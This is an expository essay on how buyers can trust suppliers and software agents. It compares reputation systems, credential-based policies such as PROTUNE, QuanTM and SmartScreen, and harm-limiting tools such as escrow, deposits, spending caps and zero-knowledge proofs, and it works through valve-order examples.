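The inequality explains how a reliable supplier can start to cheat even though nothing about the supplier has changed. Suppose a manufacturer sells one batch of valves a month for $10,000 at a cost of $9,000, with a monthly δ of 0.95. Its future profits are worth $19,000, and shipping nothing would save it only $9,000, so it ships. If a buyer pays in advance for three batches at once, shipping nothing saves $27,000, which is more than the future profits are worth, so the manufacturer does better by keeping the money. Its record is the same in both cases, so a buyer who looks only at the record can't tell that the larger order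 is riskier.

Jøsang and Ismail describe how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, built up partly through honest sales and partly by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through. Jøsang and Ismail conclude that a reputation is an asset its owner can "cash in" through one large fraud.

Punishing every failure forever would also be a mistake, because even honest sellers have bad luck. Under Cabral's milder rule, buyers stay away for a fixed number of periods after a product breaks and then return. Suppose that making a product work costs the seller half of what a working one is worth, one sound product in ten breaks anyway, and δ is 0.95. By his formula, a boycott of one period is too short to keep the seller honest, two periods are enough, and a longer boycott only wastes trade. A buyer who wants to punish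 efficiently should therefore sometimes avoid a seller it believes to be honest, which would make no sense if the record were used only to predict the seller's behavior.

The temptation to cheat also varies over time. In Cabral's model of lending, a borrower whose returns fluctuate is harder to trust than one that earns the same average return every period, because it must prefer repaying even when business is poor. A buyer that uses average profits for π will therefore overestimate how much it can safely pay in advance.

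### When a record can do these jobs

Judging agents by past behavior requires an identity that lasts. Rasmusson and colleagues observed that a program, unlike a firm, has no physical presence to guarantee that it will still exist later, and that people can copy it without limit or change it beyond recognition. "Reputation demands identity", as they put it, but the identity need not come from an authority. Anyone can create a signing key and remain anonymous, and a reputation begins to form when the holder uses the key a second time. However, an agent with a bad record can create another key.

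Customers must also report honestly on what happened. Some lie, many don't report at all, and Jøsang and Ismail note that negative feedback is especially hard to obtain. Witnesses may also leave the system. When many have left and a buyer has no experience of its own, FIRE has to rely mainly on the references that sellers carry, according to *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025).

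Reputation deters a seller from behaving badly only if the seller expects further deals and buyers care about its record. The only maker of an essential valve has little to fear from bad ratings, since its customers will come back anyway.

Finally, someone has to be able to see the outcome. A customer notices at once if a batch doesn't arrive, but if the supplier has used a cheaper alloy that cracks after three years, the customer will probably have rated the deal as good well before it cracks. The record then misleads later buyers, and the threat of a bad rating does little to discourage the substitution. A supplier that quietly sells its customers' order data may never get a bad rating for it.

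### The newcomer's problem

If buyers judge only by past behavior, the certified valve supplier stays at 0.5, gets no orders and so never acquires a record. Established suppliers keep the market even if the newcomer is better. Some systems deliberately put newcomers at a greater disadvantage. SPORAS, an early rating system that Huynh and colleagues used for comparison, gives new users the lowest possible score so that nobody gains by leaving and rejoining.

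Part of the answer is that 0.5 reflects a lack of data, not a finding that half of all newcomers cheat. If the buyer knows from the market's history that nine newcomers in ten deliver, it can start from 0.9 and order straight away. Teacy and colleagues' model allows for such prior information. In FIRE's simulations, buyers judged unknown sellers by the average they had experienced so far, and tried them often at first and less often as they learned.

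A buyer without such statistics can test a newcomer with small orders. By the beta estimate, a newcomer that delivers five times out of five reaches 6/7, or 0.86, which is enough for the full valve order. If each trial order is one-twentieth of the usual size, the buyer pays $500 for valves worth $600 to it. At an estimate of 0.5, the first order loses $200 on average (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 500). If it arrives, the estimate rises to 2/3 and the next order loses $100 on average. The average loss keeps shrinking with each delivery until the fifth order breaks even. A buyer who stops at the first failure can expect to lose about $270 over the whole trial, compared with $4,000 if it places the full order at once.

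The trial is cheap but not always worth doing. If the buyer knows nothing about the newcomers, it should expect only one in six to pass all five tests. At that rate, the prospect of one full order afterwards doesn't cover the cost of the trial, but the prospect of four does. Small trials therefore suit a buyer looking for a regular supplier better than one that needs valves once.

Trials reveal incompetence more reliably than bad faith. A newcomer that can't make valves will probably fail one of the five trials, but one that plans to disappear with the first $10,000 payment can deliver all five and make $50 on each.

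## The case for combining credentials with reputation

The main reasons to combine credentials with reputation are to make fraud riskier and to penalize poor work. A newcomer might deliver five small orders to gain a buyer's trust and then steal the sixth payment. This is riskier if an auditor has checked its registration papers, because the buyer then knows whom to sue. A certified supplier that does poor work will lose customers if they share their experiences.

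This leaves open what a buyer should do when credentials and reputation favor different suppliers, as they do for the valves. The certified supplier has no record, and the supplier with 48 good deals out of 50 has no certificate. Researchers have proposed several ways to combine the evidence. These methods differ mainly in which kind of evidence determines the final choice.

### Reputation as a condition in a policy

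The simplest method is to add reputation to the policy as one more requirement. Bonatti and colleagues did this in PROTUNE, a language in which policies are logical rules. Under one of their rules, a customer's software may reveal a credit card number only if the requester is certified by the Better Business Bureau, which vouches that companies follow their published policies, and only if the customer's trust in the requester as a trading partner is above 0.8.

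When PROTUNE reaches the condition on the trust score, it gets the score from an outside reputation package and treats it as a fact. A company can therefore change its reputation package without rewriting its rules, or consult two packages and require a good score from both.

Bonatti and colleagues also suggest that the evidence a seller requires should depend on the price. Someone selling a T-shirt for a few euros can rely on the buyer's reputation, while someone selling a flight for thousands can demand a credit card. This fits the economics of reputation, since a good reputation is worth more to the buyer than a T-shirt but perhaps less than a flight. However, a verified credit card is an unusually strong credential because it gives the seller a way to collect the money, whereas the valve supplier's certificate gives the buyer no comparable way to obtain the valves.

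In this design the policy determines the outcome, and reputation counts only toward meeting its conditions. With a threshold of 0.8, a supplier scoring 0.79 fails however good its certificates are, while scores of 0.81 and 0.99 count the same. If the pump company required both a certificate and a score above 0.83, it would reject both valve suppliers. It could avoid this with a second rule that accepts a certificate alone for small trial orders.

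A policy with such a condition is no longer monotonic, since one new complaint can turn an approval into a refusal. Customers can therefore cut off a bad supplier more easily, without waiting for the auditor to withdraw the certificate. But the supplier now gains by stopping complaints from reaching the buyer, which is the danger KeyNote's designers wanted to avoid.

### Reputation as a weight on the proof

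In *QuanTM*, West, Aviv and colleagues (2009) kept KeyNote's proofs and added a score for how far to trust each one. The group, which included KeyNote co-designer Matt Blaze, argued that a relying party should consider the reputation of the parties that pass authority on, rather than trust credentials outright.

Their example is a bicycle maker, Arrow Bikes, that keeps its orders in a database. Shops that sell its bicycles need to add orders, but Arrow Bikes is less sure about letting them look at other shops' orders. It owns two of the shops, Bikes-R-Us and Cathy's Bike Supply. Bikes-R-Us also runs a third, Driven-2-Bike, for an outside owner. The fourth, E-Bike, sells online, and Arrow Bikes worries about attacks from the internet, so one of its own two shops must approve E-Bike's requests. The policy has three possible answers, which are False, Maybe and True from lowest to highest, and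 it consists of four statements:

| Issuer | Who is authorized | Adding orders | Viewing orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLICY | Arrow Bikes | True | True |
| Arrow Bikes | Bikes-R-Us or Cathy's | True | Maybe |
| Bikes-R-Us | Driven-2-Bike | True | Maybe |
| Arrow Bikes | E-Bike, together with Bikes-R-Us or Cathy's | True | Maybe |

Suppose E-Bike wants to view orders. It can sign the request together with Bikes-R-Us. It can also sign together with Driven-2-Bike and present the credential that Bikes-R-Us gave to Driven-2-Bike, because in KeyNote a party that receives authority this way can also approve requests in the issuer's place. Both proofs are valid, and KeyNote returns Maybe for each, because it takes the lowest value along a chain and another Maybe doesn't lower it.

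QuanTM then builds a *trust dependency graph* of each proof. The graph starts at POLICY and runs through each issuer to the parties it authorized, with a junction wherever a statement requires both of two parties or either one. QuanTM assigns reputations between 0 and 1 to the links. It can rate a party, how well that party's grants of authority have turned out, and an individual credential. It doesn't rate the link from POLICY, because the relying party trusts its own policy completely.

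E-Bike's reputation is 0.67, which matches the beta estimate, (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), from Arrow Bikes' three good experiences with it and one bad one. Reports from other shops make this figure slightly more certain but hardly change it. Bikes-R-Us has a reputation of 0.72. The factor for Arrow Bikes itself is 0.92, and the factor for its grants of authority is 0.86.

West and colleagues chose to multiply along a chain and to take the lower value where two parties must both sign. The request with Bikes-R-Us scores

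(0.92 × 0.86) × min(0.67, 0.72) = 0.53.

The request with Driven-2-Bike brings in two more factors, 0.51 and 0.7, for Driven-2-Bike and for the way Bikes-R-Us's grants of authority have turned out. It scores

(0.92 × 0.86) × min(0.67, 0.72 × 0.51 × 0.7) = 0.20.

Arrow Bikes accepts a Maybe if the score is above 0.5, so it grants the first request and refuses the second. The two proofs are equally valid because every link in each permits the action, but the score also reflects how reliable the links have been, and the longer chain depends on more of them. Improving one link would not be enough, since the longer chain would still score at most 0.40 if either of the two extra factors rose to 1.

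When the policy returns True or False for a request, the credentials determine the outcome, whatever the reputation score. Reputation affects the outcome only when the policy returns Maybe. Arrow Bikes can therefore control how much influence reputation has by choosing which actions to mark as Maybe.

The 2009 paper proposed this design and left building and testing it to later work. Lee (2010), in *Conclusion and Future Work*, still listed a prototype and its evaluation among the project's aims, and the University of Pennsylvania's undated page *QuanTM Framework* describes the system as "still in development". The project did produce other systems that use reputation. The university's *QTM* lists software that spots vandalism on Wikipedia and a service that rates how reliably network operators announce internet routes.

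The closest successor is an access control system for a military vehicle program in which the US research agency DARPA wanted crowds of volunteers to contribute designs. *TrustForge*, a 2013 University of Pennsylvania paper by Chang, Gebhard and colleagues, describes the system, which builds on the same general framework and has policies that use both cryptographic credentials and users' reputations. The researchers integrated it with DARPA's VehicleForge platform, so the idea did reach working software, though this was not a test of the Arrow Bikes design.

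Böhm, Etalle and colleagues (2010), in *A Flexible Architecture for Privacy-Aware Trust Management*, built a prototype with a similar structure. It consults separate services for credentials, reputation and business performance figures, and it can nest one inside another. In their example about student job placements, a user named Eve considers only feedback from people who hold a master's degree in business administration. This puts the credential requirement on the raters instead of the party they rate. The pump company could do the same by counting ratings only from registered manufacturers, who can probably judge a valve better than a gardener can.

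### Certification as a starting value

The certified valve supplier has no record for QuanTM to weigh. Hauke, Volk and colleagues, in *Integrating Indicators of Trustworthiness into Reputation-based Trust Models*, addressed this problem in 2012 by extending an existing reputation model, CertainTrust. The model estimates the chance of a good outcome as

*E* = *c* × *t* + (1 − *c*) × *f*.

Here *t* is the share of past deals that went well, and *f* is the buyer's starting estimate for a stranger. The weight *c* rises from 0 with no deals to 1 after some chosen number of deals, for instance ten. A certificate changes only the starting estimate, which becomes

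max(*f*, min(*p*, *q*)),

where *q* is the quality level the certificate vouches for and *p* is the buyer's trust in the certifier. A certificate can therefore raise a supplier's starting estimate, but never above the buyer's trust in whoever issued it.

Suppose the pump company starts strangers at 0.5, the auditor certifies a quality of 0.95, and the company's trust in the auditor is 0.9. The certified supplier then starts at 0.9. That is above the 0.83 needed for the $10,000 order, so the company places it. If the company trusted the auditor only to 0.8, it would not place the order.

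Before the first deal, the certificate determines whether the supplier gets an order at all, but it matters less with each deal. Under Hauke and colleagues' formula, the record has a weight of 0.36 after one deal and all the weight after ten. If the valves don't arrive in the first deal, the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.58 and the buyer stops ordering. After ten deals, a supplier that has delivered nine times gets an estimate of 0.9 with or without a certificate.

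The buyer also adjusts its trust in the certifier, raising it when a certified supplier performs well and lowering it when the supplier fails. A careless auditor therefore lowers the starting estimate for every supplier it has certified. This improves on KeyNote, in which a careless auditor's certificates count in full until someone removes the auditor from the policy. The method is rough, though, because a supplier's failure lowers trust in the auditor even when the cause was a lorry breaking down.

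Hauke and colleagues simulated a market with 250 buyers and 15 sellers, and added an excellent new seller after 300 rounds. Certificates made no difference in the early rounds but helped considerably when the new seller arrived, because they gave buyers who had settled on favorites a reason to try it. But the simulated certifiers were honest and even understated each seller's quality by 0.1, so the result shows how useful honest certification would be without establishing whether real certifiers are honest.

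In their main example, certification together with the backing of a credit card company raises an unknown seller's starting estimate from 0.5 to 0.95, which they admit gives malicious sellers considerably more scope for exploitation. They answer that the certifier can withdraw the certificate after complaints and that the card company will refund the customer. The refund is the stronger protection for the first victim, because withdrawing the certificate only helps later customers.

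### Reputation carried in credentials

In the designs above, credentials and reputation come from different sources. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should hand tasks to one another, combines them by building an agent's reputation out of credentials. Once a customer has verified the result of a task, it signs a receipt stating what the agent did, when, and to what specification. The agent's reputation is the collection of these receipts rather than a single score, so a buyer can search for an agent with credentials in exactly the field it needs, such as translating legal documents.

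Tomašev and colleagues distinguish this public history from trust, which they define as each customer's private judgment of whether the history is good enough for a particular task. Each customer sets its own threshold, and may reject an agent with an excellent overall reputation when the stakes are high.

The record also determines how much freedom an agent gets, which Tomašev and colleagues call *graduated authority*. Agents with little trust have a cap on the value of each transaction and must be supervised, and these restrictions loosen as their reputation grows. For routine tasks that are easy to undo, an agent could get standing permission based on its membership in an organization, a current safety certification or a high enough reputation. Tomašev and colleagues consider static credentials insufficient for tasks in medicine or critical infrastructure, where an agent would get access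 only for the duration of one task, with a human's approval where appropriate. If an agent's reputation suddenly dropped, the system would immediately cancel its permissions and those of any agents it had passed work to.

Suppose the pump company caps each valve order at $500 or a tenth of the value the supplier has already delivered, whichever is greater. The company gains 20% of the price on each delivery. From the sixth order on, its past gains cover the loss if the supplier keeps the money, however large the orders become. But the cap delays large orders, because the supplier has to deliver goods worth $100,000, over 42 smaller orders, before it can receive one for $10,000.

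This guarantee fails if the company counts deliveries to other customers. Ten companies that rely on the same $100,000 record could each place a $10,000 order in the same week, and the supplier could keep the $100,000 without delivering anything. A shared record lets authority grow faster, but someone then has to limit the supplier's total unfilled orders across all customers.

### A hybrid in daily use: Microsoft SmartScreen

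Windows has combined certificates with reputation for more than a decade. When someone runs a program downloaded from the internet, a service called SmartScreen checks whether Microsoft knows it to be safe or malicious. Windows runs programs known to be safe, blocks those known to be malicious, and shows a warning for unknown ones.

SmartScreen keeps a record for each file, identified by its digital fingerprint, and for each certificate developers use to sign their files. Any change to a file changes its fingerprint, so an unsigned program loses its record with every update. A signed program can inherit the reputation of its certificate. The certificate gives the developer a lasting name under which a record can build up.

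For some years, one kind of certificate also substituted for a track record. An *extended-validation certificate* involves a more thorough check of the developer's identity and requires the developer to keep the signing key in special hardware. In August 2012, Microsoft announced that programs signed with one could establish a reputation immediately, even if neither they nor their publisher had any history. In CertainTrust's terms, these certificates had a very high starting value.

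Microsoft's current documentation, *SmartScreen reputation*, states that extended-validation certificates no longer bypass SmartScreen warnings and that paying extra for one solely to avoid them is no longer justified. DigiCert, one of the first two companies to sell these certificates, also tells customers that they must now build a reputation. *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep* (Lawrence, 2024) dates the automatic reputation to roughly 2013 to 2019. Lawrence works on Microsoft Defender, wrote in a personal capacity and last updated the page in September 2026. The rules for certificate issuers seem to have changed later. *Program Requirements* (Kim, 2024) quotes a Microsoft rule that treats all code-signing certificates equally from August 2024.

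A new developer with a valid certificate therefore starts as unknown. Users see the verified publisher's name alongside a warning. Microsoft gives no exact threshold for when the warnings stop, but mentions several weeks and hundreds of clean installations. The warnings put honest newcomers at a disadvantage, which is the problem certification was supposed to solve.

Microsoft still accepts one credential in place of a record, which is its own signature on programs from its store. These programs never trigger the warning. Microsoft explained in its 2012 announcement that store applications also had to pass its review. An extended-validation certificate shows only that an outside company has checked who the developer is, whereas Microsoft's review looks at the program itself, which is much more relevant to how it will behave.

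Bad behavior outweighs any certificate. If a developer signs malicious software, the certificate loses its good reputation, which can affect everything else signed with it. Developers therefore have a strong reason to guard their keys, but someone who steals an honest company's key can ruin its reputation.

A program can also lose the benefit of its certificate's reputation by accident. Lawrence describes a Microsoft employee who downloaded Adobe's Acrobat installer and saw a warning that the publisher was unknown. Adobe had inserted a different piece of data into the signature area of each download. Windows normally tolerates this, but the employee's computer had a stricter setting and treated the file as unsigned. SmartScreen could then identify the file only by its fingerprint, which was different for every download, so a well-known program appeared to be unknown.

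### True scores and sound arithmetic

There is little evidence that combined designs lead buyers to better suppliers. Hauke and colleagues' simulation assumed honest certifiers. Siddiqui and Gir (2011), in *An Integration of policy and reputation based trust mechanisms*, found that a combined system increased buyers' trust compared with the auction sites eBay and Tradera, but they measured trust with a questionnaire, and buyers may well feel safer with two kinds of evidence even if sellers behave no better.

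A signed reputation can still be false, since a supplier's business partner can sign a false receipt as easily as a true one. Honest receipts can also mislead if the supplier shows only the good ones. Fifty receipts for successful deals might come from a supplier with 50 successes in 52 attempts, whose beta estimate is 0.94, or from one with 50 in 500, whose estimate is 0.10.

Tomašev and colleagues anticipate part of this. They also describe a ledger that records every completed task, failures included, and that nobody can edit afterwards. They note that an agent could still inflate its record by accepting only easy tasks, and that a customer could report false failures to hurt a competitor. For disputes, they propose that both sides put up money and that a panel of human experts or AI agents decide who loses it. If an error comes to light after the deadline for disputes, the agent's reputation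 would still fall. These measures increase the penalty for lying, but they require the customer to trust the panel.

It also isn't obvious what QuanTM's score measures, since it multiplies the reputations of parties by the reputations of their grants of authority. If each factor were the probability that one link is sound, and the links were independent, the product would be the probability that all of them are. But then the program should also multiply when two parties must both be reliable, instead of taking the lower value. With that change, E-Bike's request with Bikes-R-Us would score 0.92 × 0.86 × 0.67 × 0.72 = 0.38, and Arrow Bikes would refuse it.

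The rule for alternatives matters just as much. When a statement accepts either of two shops, West and colleagues average the shops' reputations. Suppose Cathy's also signs E-Bike's request and has a reputation of 0.4. The average of 0.72 and 0.4 is 0.56, which lowers the score from 0.53 to 0.44, so Arrow Bikes refuses a request that it would have granted without Cathy's approval. West and colleagues acknowledge this effect and write that they neither need nor want the score to be monotonic. A dubious co-signer might be a bad sign, but it is harder to see why an extra approval from a company-owned shop should count against E-Bike.

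Their general reply is that each application should choose its own functions, but that the numbers must at least have an absolute meaning. This rules out EigenTrust, a reputation system whose scores only compare parties with one another. They also suggest reading the final score as the probability that a request is trustworthy and weighing costs against benefits on that basis. That reading can be tested by checking whether a little over half of all past requests that scored about 0.53 turned out well. If the real share were 90%, Arrow Bikes would be refusing many good requests. Anyone who deploys such a system needs this kind of data, which a design on paper could not supply, before choosing between a product and a minimum.

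Bonatti and colleagues were more cautious about mixing logic with numbers and saw no clear sign that probabilistic logic was the right way to handle trust scores. This is partly why PROTUNE leaves the calculation to outside packages. Doing so keeps the policy's logic simple, but whoever writes the rule still has to justify the 0.8.

Combined systems can also count the same evidence more than once. In QuanTM, a single bad experience with E-Bike and Driven-2-Bike can lower the ratings of both shops, the companies that authorized them and the credentials they used. The program may then multiply several of these ratings, as if each rested on separate evidence.

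The same problem arises when a policy both requires a certificate and uses it to set a starting score. Another of Bonatti and colleagues' sample rules gives anyone with a Visa card a trust level of 80 to 100. Suppose the pump company writes a similar rule that gives every certified supplier a score of 0.9, and requires suppliers to have both a certificate and a score above 0.83. A certified supplier with no deals would pass, so the certificate alone satisfies a policy that seems to require two kinds of evidence.

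Counting the same certificate twice can raise a probability enough to cause an expensive mistake. Suppose 60% of suppliers are reliable, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and reliable suppliers are six times as likely as unreliable ones to hold a certificate. The odds that a certified supplier is reliable are then 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. If the company considers only certified suppliers, starts them at 0.9 for that reason, and then multiplies the odds by six again because they are certified, it gets 54 to 1, or 0.982. That is just above the probability of about 0.98 needed for the order that could stop the assembly line. At the correct probability of 0.9, the company should expect to lose $8,200 on that order.

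Hauke and colleagues' formula avoids this mistake. It takes the higher of the buyer's own starting estimate and the certified one, so the certificate can't be added to an estimate that already reflects it, and the certificate's influence fades as deals accumulate. In PROTUNE, avoiding the mistake depends on whoever writes the rules. A careful rule writer could use the certificate's $20,000 signing limit as the gate, since that concerns authority, and let the certificate affect the estimate of conduct only once, through the delivery rate of certified suppliers.

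## The case for limiting harm instead of predicting conduct

The pump company can't be sure from a certificate or a track record that a supplier will deliver, because a supplier can decide to cheat at any time, and even a well-meaning one can become unreliable overnight by installing new negotiating software. The company can instead arrange the deal so that it loses little if the supplier cheats, or so that the supplier loses a lot by cheating.

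*The Agent Economy* (2026) takes this idea furthest. It argues that because nobody can sue an AI agent, a *smart contract*, a program running on a blockchain, should hold the payment and release it when the hired agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished the work. The two agents then need to trust only the program's code and the blockchain. The argument about lawsuits is too strong when a credential names the agent's principal, because the buyer can sue the principal, but it has some force for orders too small to be worth a lawsuit.

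### Checking before paying

In *escrow*, a third party holds the buyer's payment. According to *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the seller gets the money only after verified delivery, the buyer otherwise gets it back, and neither can take it alone.

Suppose escrow for the valves costs $100, and a failed order costs the pump company another $400 in delay. The company now gains $1,900 if the valves arrive and loses $500 if they don't. It breaks even at a delivery chance of 500/2,400, or 0.21, compared with 0.83 when it paid in advance. The certified supplier with no record, whose estimated chance of delivering was 0.5, is now worth an order, with an expected gain of $700. The order would still be worth placing if the true chance were much lower, as long as it was above 0.21.

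Escrow protects only the payment, however. If the valves don't arrive and the assembly line stops at a cost of $90,000, the company gets its $10,000 back but still loses the $90,000. Escrow therefore barely lowers the chance of delivery the company needs to justify the order, from 98.0% to 97.9%.

Escrow also fails when the supplier needs the money to do the job. In an example from Hua and colleagues, a user asks an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. Escrow can hold the agent's fee but not the $10, because the agent needs it to make the exchange. A valve maker that can't buy metal without an advance has the same problem. For such jobs, Hua and colleagues add an *underwriter*, an insurer that assesses the risk, charges the user a premium and may require a deposit from the agent. In the currency example, the premium is $0.20 and the deposit is $1. If the agent loses the money in a way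 the policy covers, the underwriter pays the user up to an agreed limit.

### A deposit the supplier can lose

A deposit changes what the supplier gains from cheating. Suppose it leaves *D* dollars with a third party and forfeits them if someone proves that it cheated. Let *G* be its gain from cheating undetected, and *q* the probability that someone catches it, in which case it loses both the gain and the deposit. Its average profit from cheating is

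(1 − *q*)*G* − *qD*.

Honesty pays at least as well if this is zero or less, which means

*D* ≥ (1 − *q*)*G* / *q*.

With *G* = 100 and *q* = 0.2, the deposit must be at least 0.8 × 100/0.2 = 400. At 400, an agent that cheats gains 100 four times in five and loses 400 once in five, so on average it gains nothing. If it could keep the 100 even when caught, the deposit would have to be at least *G*/*q*, or 500.

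The rule requires the buyer to estimate the supplier's temptation to cheat and the buyer's own ability to detect cheating. This may be easier than judging the supplier's character and record, which the rule does not use, because the buyer can infer much of the temptation from prices and partly controls its own ability to detect cheating.

In the earlier example, a sound batch of valves cost $9,000 to make and a shoddy one $3,000, so a supplier gains $6,000 by substituting the shoddy batch. The table shows the deposit that would deter the substitution, and what posting it would cost an honest supplier whose capital costs 1% a month.

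| Chance of catching the substitution | Deposit needed | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $667 | $7 |
| 50% | $6,000 | $60 |
| 20% | $24,000 | $240 |
| 5% | $114,000 | $1,140 |
| 1% | $594,000 | $5,940 |

The honest supplier earns $1,000 on the batch. If the buyer would catch a substitution only 5% of the time, tying up the required deposit for a single month would cost the supplier more than that. Slow detection causes the same problem. If the cheaper alloy cracks after three years, someone has to hold the deposit for that long, and even the $24,000 deposit would cost the supplier about $8,640.

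A larger deposit makes cheating less attractive, but it can also make honest work more expensive because inspectors make mistakes. If an inspector wrongly condemned 2% of sound batches, an honest supplier with a $24,000 deposit would lose an average of $480 per batch. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes the same trade-off in a mathematical model of agents that can abandon a bad reputation and start again.

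When the harm is large, a deposit that deters the supplier may be too small to compensate the buyer, because deterrence depends on what the supplier gains and compensation depends on what the buyer loses. The $24,000 deposit would cover just over a quarter of the $90,000 stoppage. It also wouldn't deter a competitor who wanted the assembly line to stop, since the competitor might gain far more than $6,000, and it can't deter a software fault.

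It matters who receives a forfeited deposit. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that agents deposit a bond before taking on high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence, the bond would go to the harmed party or to an insurance pool. If the pump company stood to receive $24,000, a successful false complaint would earn it 12 times as much as the valves. Paying the pool instead removes that temptation but may leave a real victim with nothing.

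### Capping the loss

A cap requires no third party. The company can order the valves in ten lots of $1,000 and pay for each only after the previous one arrives, so it can never lose more than $1,000. If every extra shipment costs $50, the cap reduces its $2,000 gain by $450. Graduated authority also uses caps but raises them as the supplier's record grows.

The cap should apply to the total of the purchasing agent's outstanding orders. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that the agent get its principal's explicit approval before making high-value or irreversible commitments. It also recommends contracts that name arbitrators and include a cancellation period, though people can undo a bad deal only at human speed.

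The price of a job can be a poor guide to the harm it may do. Hua and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that changes a company's live software, where a subtle error can cause an outage or corrupt data. Capping the assistant's fee at $200 would not limit that damage. The company would have to restrict what the assistant can access, for instance by letting it work only on a copy of the software.

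### Proving one claim at a time

Escrow and deposits both depend on someone being able to check what the supplier did. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) hopes to make more such facts checkable. *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* (Kleppmann, 2026) introduced the project in October, and the center published its own announcement in November. The center has £2.4 million from ARIA, a British public research funder. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a budget of nearly £50 million for its program on trust between AI agents.

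CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* starts with a case much like the valve order. A manufacturer's agent is looking for a new supplier, but a supplier's claims about its production and finances rest on confidential records. CCTI wants the supplier to use *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement about private data is true without revealing the data.

Kleppmann's example is a steel company that claims to use a low-carbon process. The company downloads its bank transactions with a tool that proves they came from the bank, and links each payment to a digital invoice. It can then prove that it bought no coke but did buy plenty of renewable electricity and green hydrogen, whose sellers have provided similar proofs. The company also has to show that it isn't reselling another producer's steel.

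A valve maker might use the same method to prove that it bought enough of the right alloy for the batch, without revealing where or at what price. If this raised the chance of catching a substitution from 20% to 80%, the necessary deposit would fall from $24,000 to $1,500.

Such a proof is only as reliable as the records behind it. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain that these tools can confirm which source the data came from, but not that the source is right. A steel company could keep its coke purchases out of the records by paying from a second, undisclosed bank account. CCTI describes its goal as verification "without trusted intermediaries", but the design Kleppmann outlines uses data from banks, sensors and certification bodies, all of which the buyer would have to trust. This is still better than taking the supplier's word, because a false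 claim would require a false record from someone else or a gap in the records.

The project has only begun, and Kleppmann calls its central idea a hypothesis. The team plans to measure whether such proofs help AI agents that distrust each other reach agreement. The project builds on narrower work in *Emission Impossible* (Man, Kleppmann and Madhavapeddy, 2025), which describes a way for data centers to prove their carbon emissions to customers without disclosing private figures. The method counts emissions from electricity but not from manufacturing the hardware. Proofs of this kind concern what has already happened, so a valve maker could prove that it bought the alloy and still never ship the valves.

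### Enforcement and reputation in simulations

In *An Agent-based Simulation Approach to Comparative Analysis of Enforcement Mechanisms*, Balke, De Vos and Padget (2013) directly compared punishment with reputation by simulating groups of mobile phones that needed the same file. Each phone could download part of the file and send that part to the others over a short-range link. This used less battery than downloading the whole file. A phone could save even more battery by taking the others' parts and sending nothing.

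The simulated populations had 200, 400 or 800 members, with varying mixes of honest phones, malicious phones that always cheated, and self-interested phones that cheated when they gained from it. Some populations had no enforcement. In others, phones avoided partners that had cheated them (the researchers call this *image* information), or also asked their neighbors for reports. In the rest, between 0.5% and 5% of the agents were police, which joined groups, did their share of the work and fined cheats three times their gain. Balke and colleagues ran each of 468 combinations of settings 50 times and compared average energy use, including the energy used for enforcement.

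Police saved the most energy. Relying on personal experience also saved energy, but relying on reputation used more than having no enforcement at all. Requesting and sending reports drained batteries, and malicious phones spread bad reports about others, which phones accepted if they didn't know the source. Phones also met the same partners too rarely to learn whose reports to trust. Populations with 5% police used more energy than those with 1%, 2% or 3%, because the extra police consumed energy without significantly reducing cheating.

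The result for reputation probably doesn't carry over to the valves, since a few messages cost almost nothing compared with a $10,000 order. The result for police is more relevant, but the simulated police never mistook an honest phone for a cheat and could always collect the fine. In a real market a cheat may disappear before paying, which is why it helps to take a deposit in advance. By the rule above, a deposit of three times the gain is enough if the buyer catches at least a quarter of cheats.

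*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar ranking with AI agents. Six language models played four games in which each player gains by cheating but everyone does better if all cooperate. In one game, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 3 and its partner 0. Under one arrangement, players could first propose and vote on contracts that attached payments to particular actions. For example, if a contract made a cheat pay its partner 2 points, cheating a cooperative partner would leave it with 1 point instead of 3, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

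With no such arrangement, the models achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. Showing players their partners' past behavior raised this to between 23% and 32%, depending on how much history they saw, and contracts raised it to 80%. But the games recorded every action correctly and made every payment automatically, so *q* in the deposit rule was 1. The experiment therefore shows how well contracts work when checking is perfect.

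### When checking is expensive or comes too late

Suppose a supplier mixes 10% bad valves into a large batch. Testing 10 valves at random finds a bad one 65% of the time, and testing 30 finds one 96% of the time. If each test costs $50, the 30 tests use up $1,500 of the company's $2,000 gain. For legal advice or research, judging the work properly may cost as much as doing it.

Some harm can't be undone even if someone detects it at once. A supplier that leaks the company's designs can't take them back. Hua and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no agreed way to price harms such as lost privacy or defamation. Without a price, nobody can say how large the deposit or insurance payout should be.

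A well-funded fraudster can also find $24,000 for a deposit more easily than a small, honest workshop can, so requiring deposits may shut out the same newcomers that relying on reputation does. An insurer could help by accepting a smaller deposit from suppliers it considers safe. Hua and colleagues simulated such insurance over 5,000 transactions. When the premium just covered expected losses, insurance cut users' losses by 61%, but the insurer lost money. When the premium was twice as high, the insurer made a profit, but users chose insurance in 13% of transactions instead of 45%, and their losses fell by only 24%.

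The simulation assumed that providers become less willing to take part as the deposit rises, so it can't show how strong that effect is in practice. It also gave each job a fixed risk of failure, so deposits could prevent failures by stopping risky jobs from going ahead, but they couldn't serve the deposit rule's main purpose, which is to encourage more care.

Someone must also decide whether the supplier cheated. Under ERC-8183, a standard for escrow on the Ethereum blockchain, an *evaluator* decides whether the escrow pays the supplier or refunds the buyer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents in commerce, warns that a compromised evaluator can approve fraudulent work or reject good work. One remedy it lists is to make evaluators put up deposits too. But if a supplier offers the evaluator half of its $6,000 gain, the same rule applies to the evaluator, and a third party has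 to be able to catch the evaluator cheating. A smart contract avoids this problem when the work is a computation whose proof a program can check, but no program can tell by itself whether a crate contains good valves.

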